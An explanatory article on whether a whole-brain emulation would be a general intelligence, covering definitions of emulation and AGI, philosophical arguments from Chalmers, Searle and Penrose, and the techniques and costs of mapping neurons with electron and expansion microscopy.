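# Whole-brain emulation, artificial general intelligence and language models

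## Three questions and the terms they need

Whole-brain emulation means running a computer model that reproduces the internal workings of a particular brain. The basic method is to record how the brain's cells behave, map how they connect, and write a program in which digital cells affect one another as the real ones did. Nobody has done this for a human, but researchers have built simple models of whole worm and fly brains. The Allen Institute, a non-profit research organisation, reported in May 2026 that scientists think a human emulation is probably a few decades away.

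Two other subjects usually turn up in the same conversations. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do about the whole range of cognitive work that people can do. A language model is the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini: a neural network that learns mainly by predicting the next piece of text, and that its developers then usually train further to answer, reason and use tools. Put these together with emulation and three questions come up:

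- Could anyone build a working emulation of a human brain, and would it be generally intelligent?
- Could such an emulation go on to improve itself until people could no longer control it?
- How closely do today's language models resemble a brain?

An argument can easily shift from one of these to another. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines an emulation as a program that behaves "truly as a human" and that may also modify itself. A few lines later, it describes the uploaded person as a sort of AGI, very powerful "through fast, self-modified cognition". This step depends heavily on the definition's permission to self-modify, but an emulation that is allowed to edit its own brain may not know which edits would help.

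Suppose someone emulates a competent bookkeeper, faithfully, at real time (one second of her brain's activity takes one second to compute). The emulation can do what she can do: learn Portuguese, fill in a tax return, misjudge a friend. That looks like general intelligence. But the bookkeeper has no idea how to rewire her brain for the better, and her copy has no idea either. Its brain is now a file, which is certainly a new situation to be in. If the people running the computer keep that file locked, though, the copy cannot alter a single connection, and if they unlock it, the copy is as ignorant as she was about what to change. (Running it faster, or running a thousand of it, might change matters. That takes a further argument.)

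Self-improvement doesn't need a brain either. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI separately from "Recursive AI", a system that can carry out all of AI research and development without human input and so produce markedly better systems. By these definitions, Recursive AI could arrive before or after AGI.

How closely a program resembles a brain doesn't determine how intelligent it is. A language model might come to do the whole range of human cognitive work by means that no neuroscientist would recognise, while a perfect emulation of the worm *C. elegans* would be only as intelligent as the worm.

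### Neurons, synapses and connectomes

A neuron is a cell that specialises in signalling. It receives electrical input through its branches, and when its voltage passes a threshold it fires a spike, a pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second. The spike travels down a long fibre to the neuron's synapses, the junctions where the neuron meets others. At most synapses, the spike releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which makes the receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to fire.

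Neural activity strengthens and weakens synapses, creates new ones and removes others. This process is called plasticity, and learning and memory depend on it. The brain also contains neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that alter how whole populations of neurons respond, so the same wiring can behave differently from one hour to the next.

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons to map, an adult fruit fly about 140,000, a mouse about 70 million and a human about 86 billion, or roughly 285 million times as many as the worm.

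A connectome is also only part of what an emulation needs. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a LessWrong post, splits the problem into two largely independent challenges: scanning the brain and getting a functional model of how its neurons work. Even a perfect result on one is useless without the other. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the electron microscopes that produce nearly all existing maps show which neurons touch but capture very little about the neurotransmitters and receptors that help set each synapse's strength. The worm's wiring diagram, for example, dates from 1986, but the behaviour of even the newer worm models is still limited and often inaccurate, according to *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025).

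### What a language model is

A language model is an artificial neural network, a very long series of calculations in which simple units add up weighted inputs and pass on a number. The program first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network then uses the tokens so far to calculate the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To write, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

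The weights in that arithmetic are the model's parameters, and large models have many billions of them. They start out random. During training, the computer takes a stretch of real text and compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next. It then works backwards through the arithmetic, a procedure called backpropagation, to calculate which small change to each parameter would have made the right token more probable. The computer adjusts the parameters accordingly, and after many repetitions over an enormous quantity of text, the predictions become very good.

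Developers then train the model further, often by reinforcement learning. The model produces whole answers, and a procedure scores them, for example by using a human rater's preference or checking whether a program runs or a sum is correct. Training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The common remark that these systems "only predict the next word" therefore describes how they produce text, but not everything their developers train them to do.

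Most language models in daily use are frozen models, meaning that their parameters, or connection strengths, do not change while they run. Anything such a model picks up during a conversation is held only in the text of the conversation or in notes that other software stores for it.

### Simulation and emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues separate two words that people often use interchangeably. They take the distinction from the 2008 roadmap that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. A simulation, given the same inputs and starting conditions, matches a system's outputs, by whatever means. An emulation matches those outputs by running the same internal causes and effects, at a chosen level of biophysical detail. (Neuroscientists also say "simulation" for any run of a neural model, however faithful, so the word needs watching.)

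The "chosen level" is the level of detail at which a modeller copies the brain, perhaps spikes and synapses. Nobody proposes to copy every molecule. The model is an emulation if the causes and effects at the chosen level are the brain's own, and it can simplify anything below that level. Whether spikes and synapses are a deep enough level to reproduce a human mind is still an open question, which Zanichelli and colleagues call strictly empirical.

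Their example is a language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the writing and can produce new entries with the diarist's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up a plausible answer. An emulation of the diarist's brain would find the stored memory and report it, or find that there was none.

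A diary contains only a little information about the very complicated brain that produced it, and many different brains could have produced the same pages. No training method can recover what the pages don't determine. Some models would answer "I don't know" when asked about something missing from the diary. That answer would reflect a gap in the diary, whereas the emulation's "I don't remember" would reflect a gap in the author's memory.

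Schons, who led the project behind the survey, says that the more of your writing, speech and behaviour a language model gets, the better it matches your word choices and opinions. By the definitions above, even a good imitation would still be a simulation.

Schons also applies the word to language models in general, and told the Allen Institute that they are "in a sense" brain simulators because they replicate some human behaviour on a different architecture. The qualifier matters because a simulation in the strict sense has a target, a particular system whose outputs it should match. The diary model has such a target, but a general-purpose model learns from the text of millions of people and has no single brain as its target, so it is at most a simulation of human writing in general.

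### What counts as a minimal emulation

In practice, models fall along a scale, and Zanichelli and colleagues grade them on seven biological dimensions, from pure simulation to very fine detail. They also define a "minimal brain emulation", the least a model must have for them to call it an emulation. The middle column of the table below follows the plain-language version of this minimum in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web edition of the survey.

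| Dimension | Pure simulation | Minimum for an emulation | Most detailed level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons included | A small circuit | Approximately all of the brain's neurons | About the whole body |
| Connections | Random or artificial | An accurate connectome at the level of synapses | The same |
| Cell types | One | A diversity of types | Diverse types, possibly including cells other than neurons |
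| Model of each neuron | None specified | At least a point neuron, which ignores the cell's shape | A neuron of several compartments |
| Timing | No time, or only "before" and "after" | The timescale of spikes | Microseconds or faster |
| Plasticity | None | Not on the list | Full, including growth and pruning of connections |
| Neuromodulation | None | Not on the list | Interacting systems with feedback |

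"Whole brain" also has a numerical threshold. In the survey itself, a model qualifies if it includes at least 90% of the neurons in the biological brain; in the web edition, the threshold is 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. Under the 90% rule, a worm model needs 272 of the 302 neurons, and a human model could leave out 8.6 billion. The rule does not specify which neurons may be missing, and for a human brain that could matter a great deal.

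A model can meet every requirement in this minimum and still be a poor copy. Zanichelli and colleagues state that meeting the baseline only makes a model a candidate. Its faithfulness is measured separately, by how well its predictions match the living brain. Schons requires more of what he calls a biologically faithful emulation: multi-compartment neurons, non-neural cells, interacting neuromodulators, full growth and pruning of connections, and a virtual body for the brain to control.

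The gap between those two standards is larger than it may look, mainly because of plasticity. A model that meets only the minimum in the table could have connections that never change. A human emulated this way might know everything the original knew on the day of the scan but be unable to form another lasting memory.

### What counts as AGI

Whether that frozen person would be an AGI depends on the definition, and early definitions compared systems with the brain. The physicist Mark Gubrud, who first used the term in 1997, meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge and can stand in for people. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine definitions, including Gubrud's, and recommended dropping the comparison with the brain and defining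 AGI by what a system can do rather than how it does it. As evidence, they cited the success of language models, which perform well without learning as humans do. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) follow the same rule in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which sets out a scheme of ten mental faculties. The working definition at the start of this section also concerns what a system can do, across the whole range of human cognitive work, and leaves open whether an AGI resembles a brain.

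Published definitions of AGI differ mostly in whom the machine has to match, and at what. For "Competent AGI", Morris and colleagues require at least the median level of skilled adults on most non-physical tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues require the level of a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains, and OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The same machine can therefore meet one definition and fail another. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the language models of the day already were AGIs because they were so general, while Morris and colleagues put such models at the lowest level, "Emerging".

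Of the three definitions, only the one in OpenAI's charter, which refers to "highly autonomous systems", requires a machine to act largely on its own. None requires it to be able to redesign itself. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of such definitions, notes that the well-educated-adult definition leaves open whether performing when prompted is enough.

Morris and colleagues treat the ability to learn new tasks as a prerequisite for generality. Hendrycks and colleagues give a tenth of their total score to long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information and keep it, and say that a system with 90% overall and nothing for memory storage would be "functionally impaired by a form of 'amnesia'". In October 2025 they scored GPT-5, then a leading language model, at 57% overall and zero for memory storage. That result is a year old and is weak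 evidence about newer systems. A frozen emulation of a brilliant professor would presumably also get zero for memory storage, but most people would still call the professor intelligent.

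## Would a faithful copy of a human brain be a general intelligence?

Very probably yes, if the copy can go on learning and if "faithful" means that it behaves as a person would. Nearly all of the difficulty lies in making such a copy. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the reasoning as a short argument, which in slightly plainer words runs:

1. The human brain is a machine.
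2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, unless something prevents it, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" to mean within centuries. The things he says might prevent AI include disasters, loss of interest and deliberate bans. A reader could accept his whole argument and still expect no such system in the next fifty years.

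Chalmers defines emulating the brain as simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. By this definition, a model that was built from an excellent scan but only ever produced seizures would not be an emulation, so it would not be a counterexample to the claim that an emulation would be AI. That claim is therefore close to true by definition, and a sceptic would do better to dispute that the brain is a machine or that anyone will manage to emulate it.

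### Is the brain a machine?

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts follow laws and interact in lawful ways. Every organ other than the brain appears to be one. The most direct way to deny that the brain is a machine is to claim that a non-physical mind acts on its neurons. Chalmers is a milder kind of dualist, who thinks consciousness involves something beyond the brain's physical properties. He sees little evidence that anything non-physical influences behaviour in a way that could not be emulated, though he does not rule it out.

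Other critics accept that the brain is physical but deny that a computer could reproduce it. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas appealed to Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Lucas argued that a mathematician can see that the statement is true, so her mind can't be running on such rules. The usual reply is that she can see this only if she knows the rules are consistent, and nobody knows that about the rules of their own brain. The physicist Roger Penrose took up Lucas's argument and proposed that the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce.

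Chalmers thinks the Gödel arguments fail, but his reply to Penrose works even if they succeed. Penrose agrees that the brain is a physical mechanism, so if it does something non-computable, engineers might build a device that does it too. That device would be AI, but it would not be a program on an ordinary computer. Emulation in the usual sense requires either that Penrose is wrong about the brain or that the processes he has in mind don't affect behaviour. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) lists this requirement among the assumptions of its roadmap.

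The physics favours the view that emulating a brain would not require quantum computation. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an estimate by the physicist Max Tegmark that delicate quantum states in the brain would break down within 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹³ seconds, about ten orders of magnitude too fast to affect neural signalling. Penrose's supporters answer that some mechanism might protect these states. One proposal places them in microtubules, protein tubes inside cells, of which the brain's neurons contain roughly 10¹⁶. If each tube held a single quantum bit and they all worked together, no classical computer could emulate the brain. But that much computing power below the level of the cell would make it hard to explain why anyone has a large brain, since neurons use so much energy. Sandberg and Bostrom rate it "very unlikely" that an emulation would need quantum computation.

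A more common worry is that brains are analog and computers digital. A neuron's voltage varies continuously, whereas a program has to round it off. With M bits per value, the signal can be 2ᴹ times as large as the rounding error. Recordings of the electric fields in brain tissue show fluctuations of around a millivolt over background noise of some tens of microvolts, a ratio of at most a hundred or so. A brain can't depend on differences smaller than its own noise, so seven bits, which give a ratio of 128, should be enough. Ordinary software uses 32 or 64.

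Sandberg and Bostrom also say that if emulations kept failing and nobody could find an ordinary reason, that would be some evidence that brains do something no computer can, which would count against their view. Today's failures don't qualify, because they have an ordinary explanation. Zanichelli and colleagues report that current models are severely short of data.

### Copying a brain without understanding it

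Most ways of building an intelligent machine require someone to work out what intelligence is, or at least to find a training method that produces it. Emulation appears to require neither. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, the modeller needs a database of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules for how each part changes. The model should then be intelligent for the same reasons the brain is, even if nobody knows what those reasons are.

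They compare brain emulation to software that lets a modern computer run programs written for an old one. Someone writing such an emulator has to reproduce what the old processor did with each instruction, but doesn't need to know how a particular game was designed. Likewise, someone building a brain model doesn't need to know whether rhythmic firing across the brain helps to bind a colour and a shape into one perceived object, as some neuroscientists think. If it does, a model with correct neurons will produce the rhythm without anyone programming it in.

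The engineer Igor Aleksander objected that building something more intelligent than a human would take complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, a response to 26 commentaries on the original paper, answered that brute-force emulation could produce human-level AI first, and that the theory could come later, once researchers had an emulation to experiment on. (Going beyond human level is a different matter. Chalmers himself says that emulating brains better and better does not, past a certain point, yield more intelligent systems.)

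Modellers still need some understanding of the brain. They have to know which facts about a cell matter in order to record them, and what a healthy brain does in order to notice when their model isn't doing it. This is modest compared with a full theory of the mind, but it's still a great deal of cell biology for 86 billion neurons.

### The level at which details stop mattering

Nobody can record every molecule in a brain, so whole-brain emulation works only if most molecules don't matter individually. Sandberg and Bostrom call this property scale separation, meaning that a system's large-scale behaviour depends on its small-scale parts only through averages or simple summaries. Physicists can predict how the light in a laser builds up and dies away without following each atom, and a programmer can predict what a chip will calculate without following the currents inside it. Turbulent water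 lacks scale separation because small eddies feed into large ones, so a modeller who ignores the small ones gets the large ones wrong.

In the brain, the separation might occur at the synapse. Hundreds of chemicals are involved in how a synapse works, but perhaps a short formula could capture their combined effect on the receiving neuron. The separation might instead occur at a lower level, where the modeller can replace individual molecules with concentrations. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole-brain emulation is infeasible if there is no such separation at any level.

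Chalmers argues that a computer can simulate microscopic physics as closely as one likes, and that any machine can be emulated by simulating its microscopic physics. This argument does not rely on scale separation, but it shows only that emulation is possible in principle. A particle-by-particle model of a brain may be beyond any computer that people could build, and quantum mechanics may rule out the scan it would need. Anyone who expects a working emulation is therefore assuming that a brain can be emulated at some level above that of particles, with the finer detail left out.

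The roadmap lists eleven levels at which one might look for it, adapted from a scheme that the neuroscientist John Fiala proposed at a 2007 workshop in Oxford.

| Level | Name | What the model contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | High-level information processing, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Whole regions as units, and the links between them |
| 3 | Analog network population | Groups of neurons, with their activity averaged over time |
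| 4 | Spiking neural network | The above, plus spikes and the changing state of synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | The above, plus ion channels, currents and voltages within each cell |
| 6 | Metabolome | The above, plus concentrations of neurotransmitters and products of metabolism |
| 7 | Proteome | The above, plus concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | The above, plus the ways in which proteins assemble |
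| 9 | Distribution of complexes | The above, plus their location and the cell's internal geometry |
| 10 | Single molecules | The above, plus the position and random motion of each molecule |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

The computing required rises steeply from level 1 to level 11, while the understanding required falls. Physicists understand how molecules interact much better than anyone understands what a given patch of cortex does.

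In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants expected an emulation to need a level between 4 and 6. Two were more hopeful about high-level models, and two thought early emulations might need parts of levels 8 or 9. Fiala said that capturing what is specific to one person's brain would take at least level 4, and that capturing everything its cells compute would probably take level 6 or deeper. The participants were interested enough in emulation to attend a workshop on it, so the poll is weak evidence about the brain.

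Experimenters have changed sensory decisions by stimulating a single neuron, which suggests that a model averaging over groups of neurons, as at level 3, would lose something. These experiments don't show whether an emulation can leave out detail finer than single neurons, and that question is still open.

A team that doesn't know whether a physical property of the brain matters can include it in the model, see whether the model works, then remove it and test again. For this reason, Sandberg and Bostrom expect the first emulations to be more detailed than later ones. An essay in The New Atlantis, an American magazine, therefore demands too much when it argues that anyone emulating a mind must first know which physical properties of the brain are irrelevant to the operation of its basic units. But the team must be able to measure and simulate each property it includes, and if the list of possibly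 relevant properties is long, including them all could take more resources than anyone has.

### Body, hormones and glial cells

A copy of the brain alone, or of only its neurons, may also leave out too much. The brain depends on hormones and nutrients and constantly exchanges signals with the body. It also contains glial cells, which feed and insulate neurons and influence their firing.

None of these looks like a barrier in principle, because each is a physical process that a model could include. A brain model needs some sort of body, either virtual or robotic. People deprived of sensation and movement show mental deficits within days, and an emulation of a person would presumably do no better. The spinal cord adds only about 13.5 million neurons. A generic model of it might be enough, though the emulated person could need months of something like rehabilitation to learn to use it. Body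 chemistry involves perhaps 2,500 compounds, but their levels mostly change over seconds or longer, so the program can update them less often than neurons. Glial signals are similarly slow. Modelling glial cells as finely as neurons would multiply the storage by ten or more and the computing by much less.

Sandberg and Bostrom thought it "somewhat likely" that an emulation would need body chemistry and "possible" that it would need glia. They thought it "very likely" that it would need undiscovered neuromodulators and ion channels, since biologists were still finding new ones every year. These were informal guesses, made in 2008 by two authors sympathetic to the idea, but they show that the problem involves a long list of extra things to measure, some of them still unknown.

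Several of Chalmers's commentators made a broader version of the complaint, that human intelligence depends on a body and a culture as well as information processing. He answered that one could give the emulation a body and put it among other people, or simulate its surroundings too. In what he called "seat-of-the-pants estimates", he allowed until the end of this century for neuroscience to simulate cells, connections and plasticity well, another century for whatever else matters inside the brain, and a third century for the body and environment.

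### The copy will not stay in step with the original

A different objection grants the perfect scan and the correct level of detail, and points out that the emulation would still soon stop doing what the original does. The definitions make the problem clear. Write the state of a brain at time t as x(t), its input as I and its output as O. The brain then follows two rules:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

O(t) = g(x(t))

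The rule f gives the brain's next state from its present state and input, and g gives the resulting behaviour. A program with its own rules, F and G, strictly simulates the brain if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it stays within a fixed tolerance of the brain. A strict simulation is an emulation if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a relabelling of the states.

Chaotic systems can't meet this standard, because any initial difference between two runs, however small, grows until their details have nothing in common. Researchers have found chaos in networks of just three neurons, so a brain very probably contains it too. No scan is exact, so by the strict definition nobody can simulate a brain for long, let alone emulate it.

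But the original brain isn't exact either. Synapses fail at random, molecules jostle, and a neuron that fired at one instant could easily have fired slightly later. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard: a model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. The model would then do something that the original might have done. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, makes the same point in reply to the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who asked how exact the timing in a perfect copy would have to be. Chalmers answers that a humanlike simulation has to match "a way that a human being might have been", not any actual person.

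Suppose a bookkeeper is scanned at nine in the morning and her emulation is started in an identical virtual office. By lunchtime the two have ordered different food, and by the following week they have had different conversations and hold slightly different opinions about a colleague. This divergence matters a lot for predicting what she will do on Thursday, but hardly at all for getting the books done, since both can still reconcile the accounts.

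This defence covers only random errors. If the model makes every inhibitory synapse slightly too weak, the errors all push in the same direction and may put the emulation in a state that no healthy brain enters. Keeping errors within the noise is also hard with many billions of neurons to model.

### Would the emulation be intelligent?

Chalmers avoids most disputes about intelligence by measuring it only by what a system does and what it would do in other circumstances. By this measure, a copy that behaves like an average person is as intelligent as an average person.

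Whether a faithful copy of one person's brain is an AGI depends on the definition, because no single person can do everything people can do. An emulated bookkeeper might well meet the standard of Hendrycks and colleagues, which is a well-educated adult. She would fail the "Competent AGI" test of Morris and colleagues on the day of the scan, since nobody matches the median lawyer, programmer and translator at once. She would be even further from outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, as OpenAI's charter requires. But she could learn a wide range of these jobs, given years and a teacher, and a group of emulations of different specialists could do most of them immediately. A copy of one person is therefore a general intelligence in the same sense that a person is, which depends heavily on the ability to learn.

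The philosopher John Searle denied that such a machine would have a mind. In his best-known example, from 1980, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for answering Chinese messages. His answers are perfect, but he doesn't understand the messages, and Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. He adapted the example to brain emulation by having the man operate a system of water pipes and valves, in which each connection stands for a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The system produces the right answers, but according to Searle neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese.

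Many philosophers reject that conclusion, and a common reply is that the whole system understands even though the man doesn't. The question of AGI doesn't require settling this dispute, because the system in Searle's example gives the right answers. Someone who needs a contract translated into Chinese gets the translation even if the pipes understand nothing. As Chalmers remarks, systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

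Consciousness matters for other reasons, among them how people ought to treat an emulation. Chalmers argues that a good enough copy would be conscious. Suppose surgeons replace someone's neurons one at a time with electronic parts that do exactly the same job, so her behaviour never changes. Either her experience vanishes when one particular neuron is replaced, or it fades while she sincerely reports that nothing is different, or it continues. Chalmers finds the first two unbelievable. Godfrey-Smith suspects that experience depends on electrical oscillations in living cells, and doubts that anyone could make the replacements without disturbing behaviour. He doesn't deny that a computer could simulate the oscillations, but mainly objects to the idea that the simulation would feel anything.

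Whether the emulation would be the same person as the original is also a separate question from whether it would be intelligent. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same abilities and the same kinds of experience. It seems that killing Chalmers and sparing the twin would still leave Chalmers dead, so being the same person takes more than having the same organisation. Philosophers disagree about what else it takes.

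Someone who hopes to survive as an emulation may also need a much better scan than someone who only wants an AGI. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a paper on preserving people after death in the hope of reviving them, describes many disagreements about how much detail a scan must capture to preserve a person's identity. Because nobody can settle these disagreements yet, most people in the field favour preserving as much molecular structure as possible. An AGI project could be far less careful. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation that resembles one particular brain more than any other from a "species generic" one, which shows the full range of human behaviour and learning but need not match any particular person. An emulation of the bookkeeper without her childhood memories or sense of humour would fail as a copy of her, but it might still be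 an excellent general intelligence.

### An adult, a frozen adult and an infant

What a project would actually get depends on whose brain it copied and on whether the copy could change.

The most useful case is an adult brain with working plasticity. The emulation would start with the language, skills and general knowledge that the original took decades to acquire. It would probably lose its memories of the period just before the scan, because the brain holds some information only as ongoing activity, which a scan of preserved tissue doesn't record. Recoveries from comas, and from near-drowning in icy water that temporarily stopped brain activity, suggest that such a gap doesn't destroy the rest. After that, the emulation would learn as the original did and, if run in real time, would take just as long to learn a new language.

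"Working plasticity" covers several processes, though, which matter over different periods. Synapses change strength within minutes or hours. Some of the small spines that carry them appear and disappear over hours to days, and the branches of neurons grow and retract over months. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that an emulation meant to run for only a few days could leave out the growth of new neurons. One meant to hold a job for ten years would need to include many more of these processes, and modellers would have to model them accurately.

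The same adult in a frozen model would be far less capable. Sandberg and Bostrom expect a "severely confused mind", unable to store anything new. It might still hold a thought briefly, since the brain seems to keep working memory in patterns of activity rather than in altered connections. The nearest human comparison is Henry Molaison, who lost the ability to form new lasting memories of events after brain surgery in 1953. He could still hold a conversation and scored normally on intelligence tests. But he could also learn new physical skills with practice, which a frozen emulation couldn't do.

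Such an emulation could still be useful. A frozen emulation of a tax lawyer could answer tax questions, and its operators could restart her from the original scan for each new client. Written notes might help her get through a longer job, much as other software keeps notes for a language model. But she wouldn't remember writing them, and she couldn't learn anything that takes practice. She isn't an AGI by the standard of Morris and colleagues, because she can't learn new tasks.

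An infant's brain contains almost no knowledge, so the scan would not have to preserve any, and a typical arrangement of human wiring might be good enough. But the emulation would have to learn everything through the model's plasticity. An adult scan includes the results of decades of correct learning, even if the model's learning rules are slightly wrong. In an emulated infant, an error in those rules would affect the first words it learned and then, for years, whatever it learned by building on them. The model would also have to reproduce development, including the large-scale growth and pruning of connections in childhood.

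Somebody would then have to bring up the emulated child, which would need a body that moved and grew, and people who talked to it and looked after it, for about eighteen years in real time. The point about culture that Chalmers's critics raised applies fully here, because an infant's brain doesn't yet contain a culture as an adult's does. The project would therefore start with a system that could become a general intelligence, and its builders might wait a decade or more to find out whether they had made a mistake in the first year.

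## How a brain is mapped and recorded

An emulation of an adult or an infant has to start from measurements of a real brain. Researchers map the wiring in dead tissue and record neural activity in living animals. To get both from the same animal, they have to record first, because mapping destroys the brain.

### Preparing the tissue

Mapping starts with chemical fixation. When researchers put the animal down, they pump chemicals through its blood vessels to hold the cells in place, then remove the brain. The next step depends on the imaging method, which must capture extremely fine detail. A synapse is 200 to 800 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across, and the thinnest axons, the fibres that carry spikes away from a neuron, are only about 50 nanometres wide. To follow them, researchers generally want each voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel, to measure 10 to 20 nanometres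 on a side. An ordinary light microscope can't provide this detail because it blurs together objects less than about 250 nanometres apart.

Electron microscopy images tissue with electrons instead of light. Researchers stain the tissue with heavy metals such as osmium, which make the cell membranes stand out. They then either cut it into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick and image each one, or image the surface of a block, shave off 5 to 20 nanometres with an ion beam, and image the new surface.

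Expansion microscopy enlarges brain tissue so that a light microscope can show its fine structure. Researchers soak a section, typically 50 to 70 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) thick, in a gel that swells in water and pulls the tissue apart evenly in every direction. Routine methods enlarge the tissue 4 to 16 times in each dimension, and some recent ones reach 40 times. At 16 times, a 50-nanometre axon becomes 800 nanometres wide, which a light microscope can resolve.

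Losing a section interrupts every fibre that ran through it, and a gel that expands the tissue unevenly distorts it. Zanichelli and colleagues note that nobody has tried expansion on anything close to the size of a human brain.

### Taking the pictures

Electron microscopes have a physical resolution limit of about 0.23 nanometres, finer than brain mapping needs, but they are slow. The fastest models split the beam into 91 smaller ones and can record 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts, but they average only 100 to 200 million once downtime and sample changes are included. Ion-beam microscopes are slower still. In *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system*, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) describe running seven of them for 13 months to image one fruit fly's nervous system, 0.082 mm³ of tissue, at 8 nanometres. That works out at less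 than a million voxels a second per machine.

The best demonstration of expansion for this purpose is a method called LICONN. Its developers enlarged mouse cortex about 16 times and reached a resolution of roughly 20 nanometres from side to side and 50 in depth. They imaged 17 million voxels a second, well below the rate of a 91-beam electron microscope, and covered about 0.001 mm³ in 6.5 hours. But they used a standard light microscope, whereas an advanced electron microscope costs $0.5 million to $10 million. One faster light microscope images a whole mouse brain, expanded threefold, in 24 hours per colour, but far too coarsely to trace every neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues have proposed combining LICONN's tissue preparation with faster optics, which they think could match the speed of electron microscopy.

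X-rays, a third option, pass through tissue several millimetres thick, so the tissue needs much less slicing. An Asia-Pacific collaboration called SYNAPSE has reached an imaging speed of one cubic millimetre a minute. At that rate, a human brain would take a little over two years. However, its target resolution is 300 nanometres, which is enough to show cells and long-distance fibres but not individual synapses.

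### Tracing and proofreading

Software then lines up the images and works out which parts of each one belong to the same neuron. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes one of the main techniques, the flood-filling network. It starts from a single pixel and finds all the other pixels in the same object, much as the paint-bucket tool in a drawing program fills a shape. LICONN's developers used the same technique on expanded tissue, with about the same accuracy as on electron microscope images.

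The software sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two together, and even a very low error rate is a serious problem. One millimetre of axon, imaged every 20 nanometres, runs through 50,000 images. If the software follows the fibre correctly from one image to the next 99.99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it has less than a 1% chance of reaching the end without a mistake.

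So people have to check the results. Berg and colleagues estimate that proofreading the male fly took 44 person-years, or about half an hour per neuron at 2,000 working hours a year. Mammalian neurons are bigger and have more complicated shapes. In the largest sample of human cortex, expert reviewers spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron. For a whole human brain, that gives:

86 billion neurons × 3.5 hours ≈ 300 billion hours ≈ 150 million person-years

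Proofreading a whole human brain would take an estimated 15 million people working full time for a decade. At $10 an hour, the rate Zanichelli and colleagues assume for outsourced proofreaders, it would cost about $3 trillion. The true cost could be higher, because the sample was about a cubic millimetre and the long axons extended beyond it. It could be lower, because 69 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum and most of those are very small.

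Hiring 15 million proofreaders is impractical, so the software has to improve. In 2025 a Google team described PATHFINDER, which proposes many ways of joining the fragments and uses a separate model to identify which results are shaped like plausible neurons. In a preprint, the team reported an 84-fold increase in proofreading throughput on high-quality images. If the same gain held for a human brain, the work would fall from 150 million person-years to about 1.8 million, which is still an enormous amount of labour.

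Expansion microscopy also lets researchers give each neuron its own label. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, uses viruses to deliver genes for 18 marker proteins, so that each neuron makes its own combination of them. Researchers stain for the proteins in several rounds. If tracing software loses an axon at a damaged spot, it can look for the same combination further along. In mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory, this barcoding made automatic tracing eight times more accurate than tracing with a single colour.

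The barcodes don't have to be unique. With 25 proteins, each either present or absent, there are 2²⁵ combinations, or about 34 million, so more than 2,000 neurons in a human brain would share each one. This mostly doesn't matter, because two neurons with the same barcode are usually far apart, but it is a problem when they are connected. A neuron with 4,000 partners has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of sharing its barcode with one of them, which for 80 billion neurons means about 10 million ambiguous cases. Software could resolve some of these using the cells' positions.

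Getting the viruses into the cells is harder. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a virus that reaches only 5% to 20% of brain cells when injected into the blood. The neurons also have to be alive to make the proteins, so a human would need gene delivery throughout the brain before the scan.

### Which molecules a map shows

Electron microscope images show membranes and dense clumps of protein, and software can predict some of the chemistry the images don't show. The male fly map, for example, includes neurotransmitters predicted from how its neurons look. Gap junctions, where current passes directly from one cell to another, are hard to find with an electron microscope.

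Researchers can stain expanded tissue with glowing antibodies that stick to a particular protein. LICONN's developers used them to mark gap junctions and to tell excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones in the same images that showed the wiring. Another team stained a single mouse specimen repeatedly to make more than 20 proteins visible.

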